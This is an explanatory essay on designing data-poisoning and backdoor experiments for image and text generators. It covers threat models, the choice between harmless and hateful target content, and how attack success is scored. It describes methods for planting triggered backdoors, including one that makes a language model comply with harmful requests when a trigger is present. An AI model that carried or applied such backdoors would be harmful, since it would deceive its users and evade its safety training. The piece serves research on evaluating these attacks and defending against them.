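# Choosing the test content for data poisoning experiments on image and text generators: validity and ethics

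## What does a poisoning experiment consist of, and why must someone choose its content?

Data poisoning means changing a machine-learning model's behaviour by inserting chosen examples into its training data. The first known attack dates from 2006 and corrupted a program that wrote signatures for computer worms, according to the taxonomy of attacks on AI systems by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025). For years afterwards, most researchers poisoned classifiers, which sort an input into one of a fixed list of categories. More recent work also covers generative models, which produce pictures or text. With these, the experimenter has to make an extra decision about what the poisoned model should produce. This output, called the *target content*, can be a picture of a cat or an antisemitic caricature.

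Researchers rely on experiments because documented attacks are scarce. NIST describes three, including one in 2016 in which Twitter users took less than a day to corrupt Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations there. Nobody can tell from so few cases how many bad examples it takes to alter a modern image generator, or whether a filter would catch them. Researchers therefore carry out attacks themselves, and the content they choose affects how much their results reveal about an attacker who would choose different content.

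### How generators learn

A text-to-image diffusion model, such as the openly available Stable Diffusion, learns from captioned pictures. At each step of training, the software adds random noise ε to a picture (in Stable Diffusion, to a compressed version of it). A neural network receives the noisy picture and its caption and outputs an estimate ε̂ of the noise. The software then adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared error ‖ε − ε̂‖². After enough repetitions, the network can make new pictures. As Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023) describe in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, generation starts from pure noise, the network removes some of it at every step, guided by a numerical encoding of the prompt, and a decoder turns what remains into an image.

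A large language model usually learns in several stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a vast amount of internet text. In supervised fine-tuning, it does the same on a much smaller set of good answers. In preference training, the last stage, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and reinforcement learning shifts the language model towards answers with high predicted reward.

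Training a model to estimate noise or predict the next token includes no check on whether an example is true or decent. A picture of a toaster captioned "cat" changes the weights by the same arithmetic as a correctly captioned picture, so poisoning needs no mechanism beyond ordinary training.

### Where poison can enter

Pretraining data is the most exposed, since developers gather it from the open web. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) puts the datasets behind models like Stable Diffusion at 500 million to 5 billion images, and says collectors typically remove only the pairs whose captions are inadequate or fit the image badly. Attackers can also poison fine-tuning data, because companies keep updating existing image models on newly collected pictures, and developers of language models may take example answers and the comparisons for preference training from large numbers of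 contributors. A user may also download a finished model that someone else has already altered. NIST classes this as *model poisoning* because the attacker controls the model's weights directly, though the attacker may well have changed them by training on poisoned examples.

A *threat model* is the researcher's statement of what the attacker wants, can access and knows. Shan and colleagues assume an ordinary internet user who can slip a small number of picture–caption pairs into the training data and has an open-source image model to experiment with, but no access to the developer's training process. Wu and colleagues describe an attacker with full control of fine-tuning, either as a contractor hired to do it or as someone who uploads the result to a model-sharing platform such as Hugging Face. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, took the position of the buyer,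 who receives a finished model from an outside supplier and has to decide whether to trust it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on the programme's work.

The threat model determines which obstacles the target content faces. Hateful pictures posted on the web must get past any filtering the developer applies before training, but a contractor with full control of fine-tuning faces no such filter. Testing with a harmless picture instead therefore understates the difficulty of the attack more in the web-scraping case than in the contractor case.

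### Triggers and targeted prompts

A *backdoor* is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular *trigger*, such as a word, a phrase, or a coloured patch in the corner of a photograph. (The TrojAI programme calls a backdoor a "trojan".) Someone has to put the trigger into the input, so in the usual account the attacker acts twice, once during training and again when the model is in use.

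Other attacks need no trigger. The attacker picks a *targeted prompt*, an ordinary request such as "a photo of a cat", and changes what the model produces for it. The victim unknowingly sets off the behaviour by asking for a cat. Wu and colleagues assume that the attacker would pick a prompt that members of a particular community are likely to type.

### From choosing a label to choosing content

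BadNets, the first backdoor attack on image classifiers, appeared in 2017. Its makers added a small patch to some training images and changed the labels of those images to a class of their choice. The trained classifier then assigned any image with the patch to that class. TrojAI's early rounds worked similarly. The evaluators pasted traffic signs onto street scenes, added a coloured polygon to some of them, and changed their labels, for example from class 2 to class 3. The target in such an experiment is one of the classifier's existing classes. Any harm comes later, when a car or a security gate acts on the wrong classification, and the experimenter never has to possess offensive material.

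A generator allows a far wider range of possible targets. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for backdoors in diffusion models, sorts them into five types. The poisoned model may output one fixed image, add a patch to every image it generates, add an extra object, replace one object with another, or impose a style. Each type leaves the specific content for the experimenter to choose. The fixed image, for example, could be a cartoon cat or a piece of propaganda, and the training code would be the same.

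Someone has to supply the test content, which usually means possessing it or making it. Some of the attacks that Lin and colleagues cover are a partial exception, because the training target is whatever the unpoisoned model generates from a different prompt. The experimenter writes only a few words and doesn't have to collect images beforehand. However, this works only for content the model can already generate, and the experiment still produces the images.

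### A harmless experiment, taken apart

Suppose a researcher invents a cartoon figure, a purple creature with one eye and a top hat, and draws 20 pictures of it. She captions every picture "a photo of a cat". These 20 image-caption pairs are her *poisoning set*. She wants a copy of Stable Diffusion poisoned with them to draw the creature whenever someone asks for a photo of a cat.

The number 20 is hard to interpret unless she also says what else the model trains on. She might fine-tune on the 20 pairs alone, as Wu and colleagues do in their basic attack with 5 to 50 pictures, so that no pictures of real cats counteract the poison during that training. Or she might mix her pairs into ordinary data. Shan and colleagues updated existing models on 100,000 clean pairs, and they point out that even a common concept such as "dog" makes up only about 0.1% of the training set. At that rate, 100,000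 pairs would contain about 100 pictures of dogs. If cats are similarly common, her 20 purple creatures would compete with about 100 real cats rather than with the whole dataset, although the model's weights would also reflect all the cats in its earlier training.

Next she needs test prompts, and they have different jobs:

- The targeted prompt itself, "a photo of a cat", many times over, because every fresh sample of noise gives a different picture. Wu and colleagues generated 100 images per case, Shan and colleagues 1,000.
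- Rewordings such as "a picture of a cat", to see whether the change is tied to one exact string.
- Neighbouring requests, for a kitten or a dog, where the creature might turn up uninvited.
- Unrelated requests. Wu and colleagues drew 2,000 captions at random from MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs.

She also needs an unpoisoned model for comparison, because generators make mistakes even without poisoning and automatic judges mislabel correct images. The classifier that Shan and colleagues used to score their attacks marked up to 8% of the images from clean models as showing the wrong thing, so a success rate of 5% from that classifier would not be evidence of poisoning. In TrojAI, where the task was to tell poisoned models from clean ones, the evaluators built 19,264 models and left about half of them clean.

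The researcher's imaginary attacker has two goals. The attack goal is for the targeted prompt to produce the purple creature. This is measured by the *attack success rate*, the share of test outputs that show the target behaviour when it is meant to appear. The *stealth* goal is for the model to behave normally on everything else, because a service owner who notices purple creatures in the dog pictures will discard the model. A model that drew the creature for every prompt would have a perfect attack success rate but no stealth.

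To turn this into a backdoor experiment, the researcher adds a nonsense word, the trigger, to her 20 captions, includes correctly captioned cats without the word, and tests each prompt with and without it. A careful design also includes examples where the trigger should have no effect. TrojAI's evaluators placed their coloured polygons on some traffic signs whose labels they left correct, so that the classifier had to learn the combination of sign and polygon rather than the polygon alone.

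The evaluation dataset comprises the poisoning set, the clean data, the test prompts and usually some reference pictures of the target for comparison with the outputs. Nobody needs to think about where these files go if the target is a purple creature, but a hateful image would be in both the poisoning set and the reference pictures. The experiment would also generate hundreds of new variants of it, and anyone with a copy of the poisoned model could produce more.

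### Proxy targets and realistic targets

The purple creature is a *proxy target*, harmless content that stands in for the harmful content an attacker would want. A *realistic target* is the kind of content a real attacker would choose. Wu and colleagues used hateful memes as realistic targets, including the Happy Merchant, an antisemitic caricature that circulates on fringe forums.

Whether a picture counts as a proxy depends on which attacker the researcher has in mind. Shan and colleagues made models draw cats in response to the word "dog". If the attacker wants to spread propaganda, the cat is a proxy. But they also propose that artists and publishers use the method against companies that scrape their work without permission. An attacker with that aim only wants to stop "dog" from producing dogs, so the cat is a realistic target because it works as well as any other picture.

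An experiment can also be only partly realistic. Wu and colleagues used real memes but paired them with stand-in prompts about cats and dogs. Their example of a plausible attack pairs the Happy Merchant with the prompt "a photo of a kippah", the head covering worn by Jewish men, but they left that pairing out of their experiments to avoid misuse of the results.

### Two kinds of validity

*Construct validity* concerns whether a score measures what it is said to measure. TrojAI had this problem with language models. In an early design, the evaluators trained models to answer a fixed trigger phrase with a fixed response, and the models memorised the phrases, which made the backdoors very easy to find. Given only the word "mercury", a poisoned model would complete the trigger, "mercury laboratory thermometer". A detector could have earned a high score on those models by spotting memorised strings,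 but the score was supposed to measure skill at finding backdoors in general. The evaluators then changed the planted behaviour so that, on the trigger, the model answered the user's question correctly and then moved into an advertisement for a fictional product, in wording that varied with the question. Reese and colleagues regard this as a marked improvement. Both versions were harmless, so the improvement came entirely from choosing a better harmless target.

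*External validity* concerns whether a result holds outside the conditions of the experiment, including for other target content. Even if 20 images of the purple creature are enough to make the prompt "a photo of a cat" produce that creature, 20 copies of the Happy Merchant might not have the same effect. The caricature may already be in the model's pretraining data, which could make it easier to bring out, or the developer may have filtered such images out. The version of Stable Diffusion that Wu and colleagues mainly used was trained on images that had been through an automatic filter for unsafe content, which would not be expected to flag a purple creature in a top hat.

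The central difficulty in choosing test content is that safer content requires a longer inference from the experiment to a real attack. The researcher with the purple creature observed that training tied a common caption to an odd picture. To claim that an attacker could make an image service show antisemitic pictures to Jewish users, she would have to argue, without having tested it, that the model would learn the caricature as readily as the creature, that the caricature would get past the filters on the training data if it came from the web, that no filter on the finished images would stop it, and that viewers would recognise it as antisemitic. Text raises a similar problem. An attack that makes a language model print gibberish in response to a trigger has no safety training to overcome, but one that makes it give a dangerous answer may have to overcome training to refuse that exact request.

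If she used the caricature itself, she could test several of these steps directly. She would also have a folder of antisemitic images and a model that makes more on request, and someone would have to look at the output to score it.

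## How is the success of an attack scored, and does the score capture harm?

After poisoning her model, the researcher generates 100 pictures from the prompt "a photo of a cat" and needs to count how many show the purple creature. She could check them herself, but a study that compares several attacks may generate tens of thousands of images, so most researchers use software to score them. The software may compare pixels, compare numerical summaries of whole images, or ask another model a question about each image. Which method works depends on the target content.

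### Checking for one exact image

Scoring is easiest when the attack is supposed to reproduce a single fixed image. Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, altered a generator of celebrity faces so that it produced one particular picture of a cat whenever its starting noise contained a pair of eyeglasses. The cat was a proxy for an inappropriate image. To score attacks of this kind they used the *mean squared error* (MSE). If the target image y and the generated image ŷ each consist of n pixel values, then

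MSE(y, ŷ) = (1/n) Σⱼ (yⱼ − ŷⱼ)²

An exact copy has an error of 0. Chou and colleagues generated 10,000 images from noise containing the trigger and reported the average error.

An average can hide very different results. An average error of 0.1 could come from 100 mediocre copies, or from 50 perfect copies and 50 failures with an error of 0.2 each. In a follow-up, Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, therefore also counted an image as a success if its error fell below a threshold φ. Averaged over N images, this gives a success rate:

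success rate = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[MSE(y, ŷᵢ) < φ]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The rate is easier to interpret than an average error, but it depends on φ, which the researcher must choose.

Both versions fail when the target can appear in a different position. Suppose the target is a pattern of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, alternating between black (0) and white (1). A copy shifted sideways by one pixel is wrong at every pixel and has an error of 1, the worst possible. A blank grey rectangle, with every pixel at 0.5, has an error of only 0.25, so it scores as the better copy, although any viewer would choose the shifted stripes.

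### Comparing images by their content

The purple creature could stand on the left or wave its hat and still count as a success. Memes raise the same problem because people keep redrawing them. Wu and colleagues therefore compared *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that a trained network computes from an image, and images with similar content tend to get similar lists. The usual way to compare two embeddings a and b is their *cosine similarity*:

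sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It equals 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction. Wu and colleagues computed embeddings with BLIP, a network trained on images and text, and averaged the similarity between the target meme t and each of m generated images:

S = (1/m) Σₖ sim(E(iₖ), E(t))

Here E(iₖ) is the embedding of the k-th generated image. S was reported as a percentage, so it is easy to misread as a success rate.

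With only five poisoned examples, for instance, the pictures generated for "a photo of a cat" scored 52.85% for similarity to Pepe the Frog, a cartoon character that hate groups have adopted. Wu and colleagues also compared an unpoisoned model's pictures of cats with its pictures of trucks, and those scored 60.49%. A score near 50% can therefore occur without any meaningful resemblance, so 52.85% does not show that the attack half succeeded. Wu and colleagues themselves took it as a sign that the attack needed more poisoned examples.

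The Pepe score comes from comparing 100 generated images with one drawing from the web, while the truck score comes from comparing two groups of 100 generated images and averaging over all 10,000 possible pairs. Pictures that one model generates from two "a photo of a…" prompts probably share a photographic look, which would raise their similarity, whereas a photograph of a cat and a flat cartoon frog have less in common. So 60.49% can't serve as the zero point for the Pepe score, and shows only that unrelated content can score far above 0%.

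The right baseline is the score that an *unpoisoned* model gets for the same prompt against the same target:

gain = S(poisoned model) − S(unpoisoned model)

The poison would have added about 8 points if ordinary cat pictures scored 45% against Pepe, but almost nothing if they scored 52%. Five examples of the Happy Merchant produced a score of 77.31%, far above the figure for Pepe. Each target needs its own baseline, because some of that gap could exist before any poisoning if cat pictures are more similar to the Happy Merchant than to Pepe.

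Each prompt needs its own baseline too. When Wu and colleagues attached Pepe to the prompt "a photo of a cartoon frog" instead, five examples were enough for a score of 84.86%. An unpoisoned model given that prompt would presumably draw something that resembles Pepe much more than a cat does, so the poison can't account for the whole score.

Wu and colleagues chose poisoning images with a similarity of at least 0.9 to the original meme. A model that had learned to copy these images would therefore score somewhere above 90%, which is the realistic maximum for the attack. The 81.34% they reached with the Happy Merchant is closer to that maximum than to 100%.

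Researchers can also compare an image with a sentence. CLIP, another network trained on images and captions, produces embeddings for both, and the *target CLIP score* is the cosine similarity between the generated image and a description of what the attacker wanted:

target CLIP score = sim(CLIP(image), CLIP(target text))

Lin and colleagues used the CLIP score, multiplied by 100, to compare five attacks meant to turn dogs into cats. The attack with the highest score, 26.68, produced a recognisable cat in only 37.1% of images, according to an image classifier. Another attack produced one in 95.4% of images but scored 23.88. This is probably because the score compares the picture with the whole sentence. If the prompt describes a dog on a red sofa, a picture with the sofa and an imperfect cat may match the sentence better than one with a perfect cat and no sofa.

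### Asking a judge

The attack success rate avoids similarity scales altogether, because a judge decides for each output whether the target behaviour is there:

ASR = (1/N) Σᵢ J(xᵢ)

J(xᵢ) is 1 if the judge finds the target in output xᵢ and 0 otherwise. The judge may be a person, an image classifier or a general-purpose model that can answer questions about pictures.

Lin and colleagues scored the same attacks with two models. One was a standard image classifier, a vision transformer (ViT). They listed all the categories that count as a cat and checked whether the classifier had picked one of them. The other was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts text and images, which turned the attacker's goal into a yes-or-no question and answered it for each picture.

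The classifier and GPT-4o often gave different success rates for the same attack. EvilEdit, an attack that edits a model's weights directly, scored 37.1% with the classifier and 61.1% with GPT-4o. The choice of judge also changed which attack looked stronger. An attack based on DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image model a new subject from a few pictures, scored higher than EvilEdit with the classifier (43.3%) but lower with GPT-4o (51.3%).

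Lin and colleagues take GPT-4o's generally higher figures as a sign that it assesses more of each picture. The classifier's results on ordinary prompts, with no trigger present, give this some support. It recognised the requested object in only about half of the images (48.5% to 54.0%, depending on the attack), and it seems unlikely that all five models had lost the ability to draw common objects such as dogs. More probably, a classifier that gives each picture one label is less reliable on scenes that contain several things, or its categories don't match the words in the prompt. However, GPT-4o's figures would also be higher if it too readily judged that an object was present. In psychological testing, agreement between different measures of the same thing is called *convergent validity*, and it counts as evidence that they measure what they are supposed to. These two judges agree only roughly,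 and finding out which is more accurate requires comparing both with labels from people.

Labels from people also allow a researcher to correct a judge's errors. Suppose that people label a sample of the outputs. Let s be the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If the true success rate is p, the judge will report

reported rate = s·p + f·(1 − p)

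and rearranging gives

p = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

For example, a judge that catches 80% of successes (s) and wrongly counts 8% of failures as successes (f) will report a success rate of 51.2% when the true rate is 60%. The correction only works if s and f were measured on the same kind of content as the experiment uses, because a judge that is excellent on cats may be poor on memes.

Chance adds further error. With 100 images and a true success rate of 60%, the observed rate will usually fall between about 50% and 70%, even if the judge is perfect. A gap of 8 points between two attacks tested on 100 images each may be due to chance.

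GPT-4o can also check the rest of the picture. Lin and colleagues use it to calculate the *preservation success rate*, which measures how much of the prompt survives apart from the part that the attacker wanted to change. GPT-4o lists the objects and details in the prompt, writes a question about each one and answers them from the picture. The score is the share of "yes" answers. One attack produced the cat 96.8% of the time by GPT-4o's count, but preserved only 5.5% of the other content the user had asked for. The success rate alone doesn't measure that loss.

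The questions depend on each other, though. Lin and colleagues give the example "Three black dogs", which yields questions about a dog, three dogs and a black dog. A picture with no dog fails all three, so a single mistake counts three times. GPT-4o also writes the questions it answers, so it never tests a detail it overlooks in the prompt.

### Scoring normal behaviour

For images, the usual measure of stealth is the *Fréchet Inception Distance* (FID), which compares a large set of generated images with a large set of real ones. An image-recognition network called Inception converts every image into a list of numbers. The researcher then computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the lists for the real images (r) and for the generated images (g):

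FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

Tr is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. The first part of the formula measures whether the two sets differ on average, and the second measures whether their variation differs. A lower FID means the generated images, as a set, look more like the real ones.

FID also needs a baseline, because even an unpoisoned model scores above 0. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the unpoisoned model scored 40.404. After training on 20 examples of the Happy Merchant meme, it scored 91.853, because the meme had begun to appear in response to many unrelated prompts. FID is good at detecting this sort of widespread damage.

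FID is much less sensitive to narrow damage. If a poisoned model went wrong only on requests for kittens, and 20 of the 2,000 captions that Wu and colleagues used for FID mentioned a kitten, only those 20 images would change, and the difference in FID might be too small to notice.

FID can even improve when someone plants a backdoor. In an experiment with celebrity faces, Chou and colleagues poisoned half of a model's training samples, and its FID was about 10% better than the original model's. The test inputs contained no trigger, and the poisoned model had received extra training on faces that the original had not, which may explain the improvement. Chou and colleagues describe a user who downloads a model and checks its FID before accepting it. A user who compared these two models on FID alone would choose the poisoned one.

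A paired comparison can detect changes that FID misses. Lin and colleagues gave the clean and poisoned models the same prompt and the same starting noise, then compared the resulting images using *LPIPS*, which measures how different two images look based on the internal activity of a neural network. Two of the attacks they tested had almost the same FID, 17.95 and 18.44, but their LPIPS scores were 0.2133 and 0.0055. The first attack noticeably changed ordinary pictures into others that looked about as realistic, while the second barely changed them. LPIPS doesn't measure whether a change is for the worse, so it works best alongside FID.

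Neither of them checks for the target itself in places where it should not appear. The simplest such check is to apply the attack score to clean prompts too. In their later work, Chou and colleagues used ten different words and symbols as triggers and measured how much each one changed a caption's embedding. When a trigger changed the embedding very little, the model couldn't tell captions with it from captions without it and produced the target image about equally often for both. The word "anonymous" worked well as a trigger with one set of captions, where it changed the embedding a lot, and badly with another, where it didn't.

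### Scoring text

With language models, the simplest target to score is gibberish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models to produce random text after a trigger and measured the result by *perplexity*, which reflects how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens w₁ to wₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁))

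where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. If a text has two tokens with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Souly and colleagues took 300 test prompts, generated text with and without the trigger, and scored the attack by the difference:

rise in perplexity = perplexity with trigger − perplexity without trigger

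The researchers counted a rise of more than 50 as a success, because by then the text had visibly broken down. The successful attacks in their main experiment ended with rises of more than 200.

The comparison with untriggered text provides a baseline, and nobody has to read the output. The score also works on a model that has only been pretrained and can't yet follow instructions, which is one reason Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as their target. But perplexity measures only how predictable text is. It would rise little or not at all if a model gave false medical advice in fluent English, and it could fall if a model got stuck repeating one word, because repetition is easy to predict.

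For a second target, switching from English to German, Souly and colleagues used three percentages. Let D(x) be 1 if the model switches language on prompt x and 0 otherwise:

- Attack success rate is the average of D(x) over prompts with the trigger.
- *Clean accuracy* is 1 minus the average of D(x) over prompts without the trigger.
- *Near-trigger accuracy* is 1 minus the average of D(x) over prompts that contain something similar to the trigger but not the trigger itself.

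A perfect backdoor scores 100% on all three measures. Near-trigger accuracy shows whether the model has learned the exact trigger or reacts to anything that looks odd, but the result depends on which near-triggers the researcher tries.

The name "clean accuracy" is a little misleading because the score doesn't measure whether the model's answers are correct. A model that answered every ordinary question with fluent English nonsense would score 100%. To check for this kind of damage, Souly and colleagues also ran their fine-tuned models on standard tests of language ability and found little difference between poisoned and unpoisoned models.

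### From the target behaviour to harm

The same three percentages can score an attack with a dangerous target. In another experiment, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Here, D(x) meant that the model had complied. Judging compliance is harder to automate than detecting German, so they had GPT-4o grade the responses using a yes-or-no version of the grading prompt from StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark of harmful questions.

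A yes-or-no score for compliance measures whether the safety training has failed, which is reasonable for a backdoor study, but it doesn't measure how much harm the answers could do. A model may comply with a request for dangerous instructions but get them wrong, or give a vague outline that anyone could find in an encyclopedia. The score treats these answers the same as accurate, detailed ones. To tell them apart, an expert in the subject would have to check the instructions, and the experiment would have to produce and keep instructions that might work.

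Hateful images are hard to score for a different reason: the harm depends on who is looking. Wu and colleagues define a successful attack as one that produces images similar enough to the meme for members of the targeted group to recognise the hateful elements. They point out that other people may see nothing wrong with the same picture until they learn what it means. Their main score, cosine similarity, does not account for the viewer. It can reflect the red lips and bulging eyes typical of the Pepe images they collected, but Pepe also circulates as an ordinary joke, and a harmless version could score as highly as a hateful one.

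Classifiers built to detect unsafe images did poorly at judging memes when Wu and colleagues wrote. The safety checker built into Stable Diffusion classified Pepe as safe. Wu and colleagues also cite results from Qu and colleagues (2023) for a classifier that was over 90% accurate across five kinds of unsafe image (sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful and political) but 44.19% accurate on hateful memes. These figures are for one classifier from 2023 and may not describe current ones, but they show that a classifier can have high accuracy across broad categories, even when one of them is "hateful", and very low accuracy on a particular kind of hateful content.

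An error of this size can reverse the conclusion of a comparison between harmless and harmful targets. Suppose that two attacks work every time, one producing a fixed picture of a cat and the other a hateful meme. A pixel comparison would give the first a success rate of 100%, while a classifier that detects 44.19% of such memes would give the second a rate of about 44%. The entire difference comes from the classifier, but readers could easily take it as evidence that harmful content is harder to plant in a model. If an image service used the same classifier to filter its output, the 56% of memes recorded as failed attacks would be the ones that reached users.

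## What do harmless targets show about image generators?

Chou and colleagues deliberately chose a cat as the image to plant in a generator of celebrity faces, and they call it a proof of concept for what could happen if an attacker used an inappropriate image. Later researchers kept the cat or chose something equally mild, such as a zebra or a black-and-white photograph. These experiments provide plenty of evidence about how image generators learn planted content, but much less about what would happen if the content were harmful.

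### The original cat

The attack, called BadDiffusion, changes the way training adds noise to pictures. In ordinary training, the noisy version of a picture x₀ at step t is

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where ε is random noise and ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. For a poisoned example, BadDiffusion uses

x′ₜ = √ᾱₜ · y + (1 − √ᾱₜ) · r + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here y is the target (the picture of the cat) and r is an ordinary training picture with the trigger, a pair of eyeglasses, pasted onto it. At the first step the mixture is almost entirely the cat picture. By the last step it is noise centred on a face wearing glasses. The network learns to reverse this process, so when generation starts from noise that contains the glasses, it produces the cat.

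BadDiffusion goes beyond data poisoning, because the attacker changes part of the training procedure as well as the data. The formula also provides the best argument for a harmless target, because the cat appears in it only as y, a grid of pixel values, and an attacker could substitute a hateful picture without changing anything else. But the formula doesn't show how much poisoned data a particular picture requires.

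Poisoning 20% of the training samples was enough to make the model produce the cat on triggered inputs. The average squared error against the cat fell from 0.385 for the unpoisoned model's faces to about 0.003. With 50% of the samples poisoned, it fell to about 0.00002, which is close to a perfect copy. Chou and colleagues ran this experiment only once.

They did more testing on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of photographs only 32 pixels square. They combined two triggers, a grey box and a stop sign, with five targets: a shoe, a hat, a simple box in the corner, and the trigger itself, either in its original place or shifted. They repeated each of the ten combinations three times. They reported squared error and the *structural similarity index* (SSIM), which compares patterns of light and dark and equals 1 when two images are identical.

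Chou and colleagues conclude that poisoning 5% of the samples is enough in most of these combinations. That seems optimistic given their results. At 5%, the average SSIM between the output and the target ranged from 0.27 to 0.65, and all ten combinations exceeded 0.9 only at 10%. However, a low average could come from a mixture of perfect copies and complete failures, which might be enough for an attacker.

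The choice of harmless picture also affected the results. With the grey box as the trigger and 5% poison, the shoe reached an SSIM of 0.63 and the hat only 0.31. With the stop sign as the trigger, the hat reached 0.65 and the shoe 0.42. By 20% poison, all ten combinations scored 0.989 or above, so there was almost no difference between them.

A comparison between harmless and harmful targets needs several pictures of each kind, tested at more than one poison rate. Suppose a researcher plants one picture of a hat and one hateful meme at a low poison rate, and the meme scores 0.3 lower. Two harmless pictures can differ by that much, so she could not attribute the gap to the meme's hatefulness.

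The choice of target picture also affected the attack's stealth. When Chou and colleagues used the grey box as the trigger and poisoned half the samples, the model's ordinary output had a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID, lower is better) of 20.10 with the corner box as the target and 8.42 with the shoe. They suggest that colourful or complex targets keep the model from overfitting to them. If so, an experiment with a very simple proxy might exaggerate the damage an attack does to the rest of the model. A meme is at least as complex as a shoe, but results from pictures 32 pixels wide may not carry over to larger ones.

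### How the cat became a convention

In *VillanDiffusion*, their follow-up study, Chou and colleagues reused the image triggers and targets from BadDiffusion, including the hat and the corner box. The new attack was designed for faster methods of generating images, called samplers, on which BadDiffusion performed poorly. Reusing the pictures makes the two attacks easier to compare, because a difference in their scores is more likely to come from the attacks themselves than from one picture being easier to learn.

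The cat also appeared in a different kind of experiment, in which Chou and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to produce one particular cat picture whenever a caption contained a trigger word. Both experiments required an exact copy of one picture, but the earlier generator had been trained on faces rather than cats, whereas Stable Diffusion could already draw cats.

In 2025, Lin and colleagues' BackdoorDM benchmark used the cat as the standard target for all five fixed-image attacks it tested. Four of these put the trigger in the starting noise of a CIFAR-10 generator, with 10% of the data poisoned. BadDiffusion copied the cat most accurately, with an error of 0.02, against 0.03 for VillanDiffusion and 0.07 and 0.095 for the other two. VillanDiffusion did the least damage to ordinary images. The fifth attack, the text-to-image version of VillanDiffusion, had an error of 0.001, but it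 used a different model and dataset and a poison rate of 100%, so its lower error is weak evidence that it copies the cat better than the others.

The shared target was also useful for testing defences. Lin and colleagues applied Elijah, a method that tries to reconstruct the trigger and then remove the backdoor, to the four attacks on the CIFAR-10 generator. Elijah raised the error by 0.34 for BadDiffusion, which means the model had largely stopped producing the cat. For an attack with an invisible trigger, it raised the error by 0.00. Both attacks planted the same picture, so the picture can't explain why Elijah worked on only one of them.

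But experiments with the same target can produce very different results. Lin and colleagues also ran BadDiffusion on the celebrity faces, with nearly the same trigger, target and poison rate as Chou and colleagues: glasses, the cat and half of the samples. The original attack worked almost perfectly, but this one nearly failed. The error was 0.26, compared with about 0.00002 in the original study, and the FID was 57.43 instead of 7.51. Lin and colleagues trained for 50 passes through the data, half as many as Chou and colleagues, and suggest that the attack may need more.

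Using a conventional target is reasonable when the aim is to compare methods, since a researcher who picks a new picture has to rerun the older attacks to compare results. Convention is a weaker reason when the aim is to estimate danger, because the cat's popularity in earlier papers has no bearing on what an attacker would plant. Researchers also learn nothing about other pictures by reusing the same one.

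### Five kinds of target on one benchmark

BackdoorDM covers nine attack methods, four defences and five types of target. The test content is mild throughout. The poisoned models produce a fixed picture of a cat, add a small image to one corner of every picture, turn a dog into a cat, or make the picture a black-and-white photograph. For the fifth type, an added object, Lin and colleagues adapted existing attacks so that a prompt for a dog would produce a dog and a zebra, or three dogs, and they present examples of the results.

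For three of the types, GPT-4o judged whether the target had appeared and how much of the rest of the prompt had survived:

| Target type | Attack | Target appeared | Other content preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in a corner | BadT2I | 99.6% | 89.7% |
| Patch in a corner | BiBadDiff | 34.1% | 25.7% |
| Dog replaced by cat | RickRolling | 96.8% | 5.5% |
| Dog replaced by cat | Textual inversion | 88.7% | 30.3% |
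| Dog replaced by cat | EvilEdit | 61.1% | 85.3% |
| Dog replaced by cat | DreamBooth | 51.3% | 60.2% |
| Dog replaced by cat | BadT2I | 40.3% | 82.2% |
| Black-and-white style | RickRolling | 96.3% | 65.9% |
| Black-and-white style | BadT2I | 91.3% | 90.7% |

BadT2I was clearly the best at adding a patch. It trains the model to treat prompts containing the trigger as if they asked for the target. No attack was good at both replacing the dog with a cat and preserving the rest of the picture. RickRolling, which alters only the part of the model that encodes the prompt, nearly always produced a cat but lost almost everything else the user had asked for. EvilEdit kept most of the scene but produced the cat less often. For the style, RickRolling succeeded slightly more often, but BadT2I preserved much more of the picture.

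The weak result for BiBadDiff is especially relevant to data poisoning because BiBadDiff only adds mislabelled examples to the training data, whereas BadT2I also changes what the model is trained to do. In the study that introduced BiBadDiff, the test prompts were "A photo of a" plus the name of a category. Lin and colleagues used longer, more varied descriptions, and they think this may explain BiBadDiff's poor performance. Even with a harmless target, unrealistically simple prompts can therefore make an attack look more effective than it is.

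Lin and colleagues warn that most of their scores, except FID and LPIPS (the measure of how different two images look), are comparable only within one target type. The warning applies to the success rates in the table because GPT-4o answered a different question for each type. Deciding whether a picture is black and white is probably easier than deciding whether a blurred animal is a cat. Even FID scores are comparable only if they use the same real images as the reference, and the benchmark uses CIFAR-10 for some attacks and captioned photographs for others.

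Lin and colleagues nevertheless compare the types, and infer that a target is easier to plant when it doesn't conflict with the prompt. BadT2I succeeded 99.6% of the time with the patch and 91.3% with the style, but only 40.3% with the cat. If the prompt is for a dog, the image can still show the dog with a patch or a change of colour, but the cat has to replace the dog.

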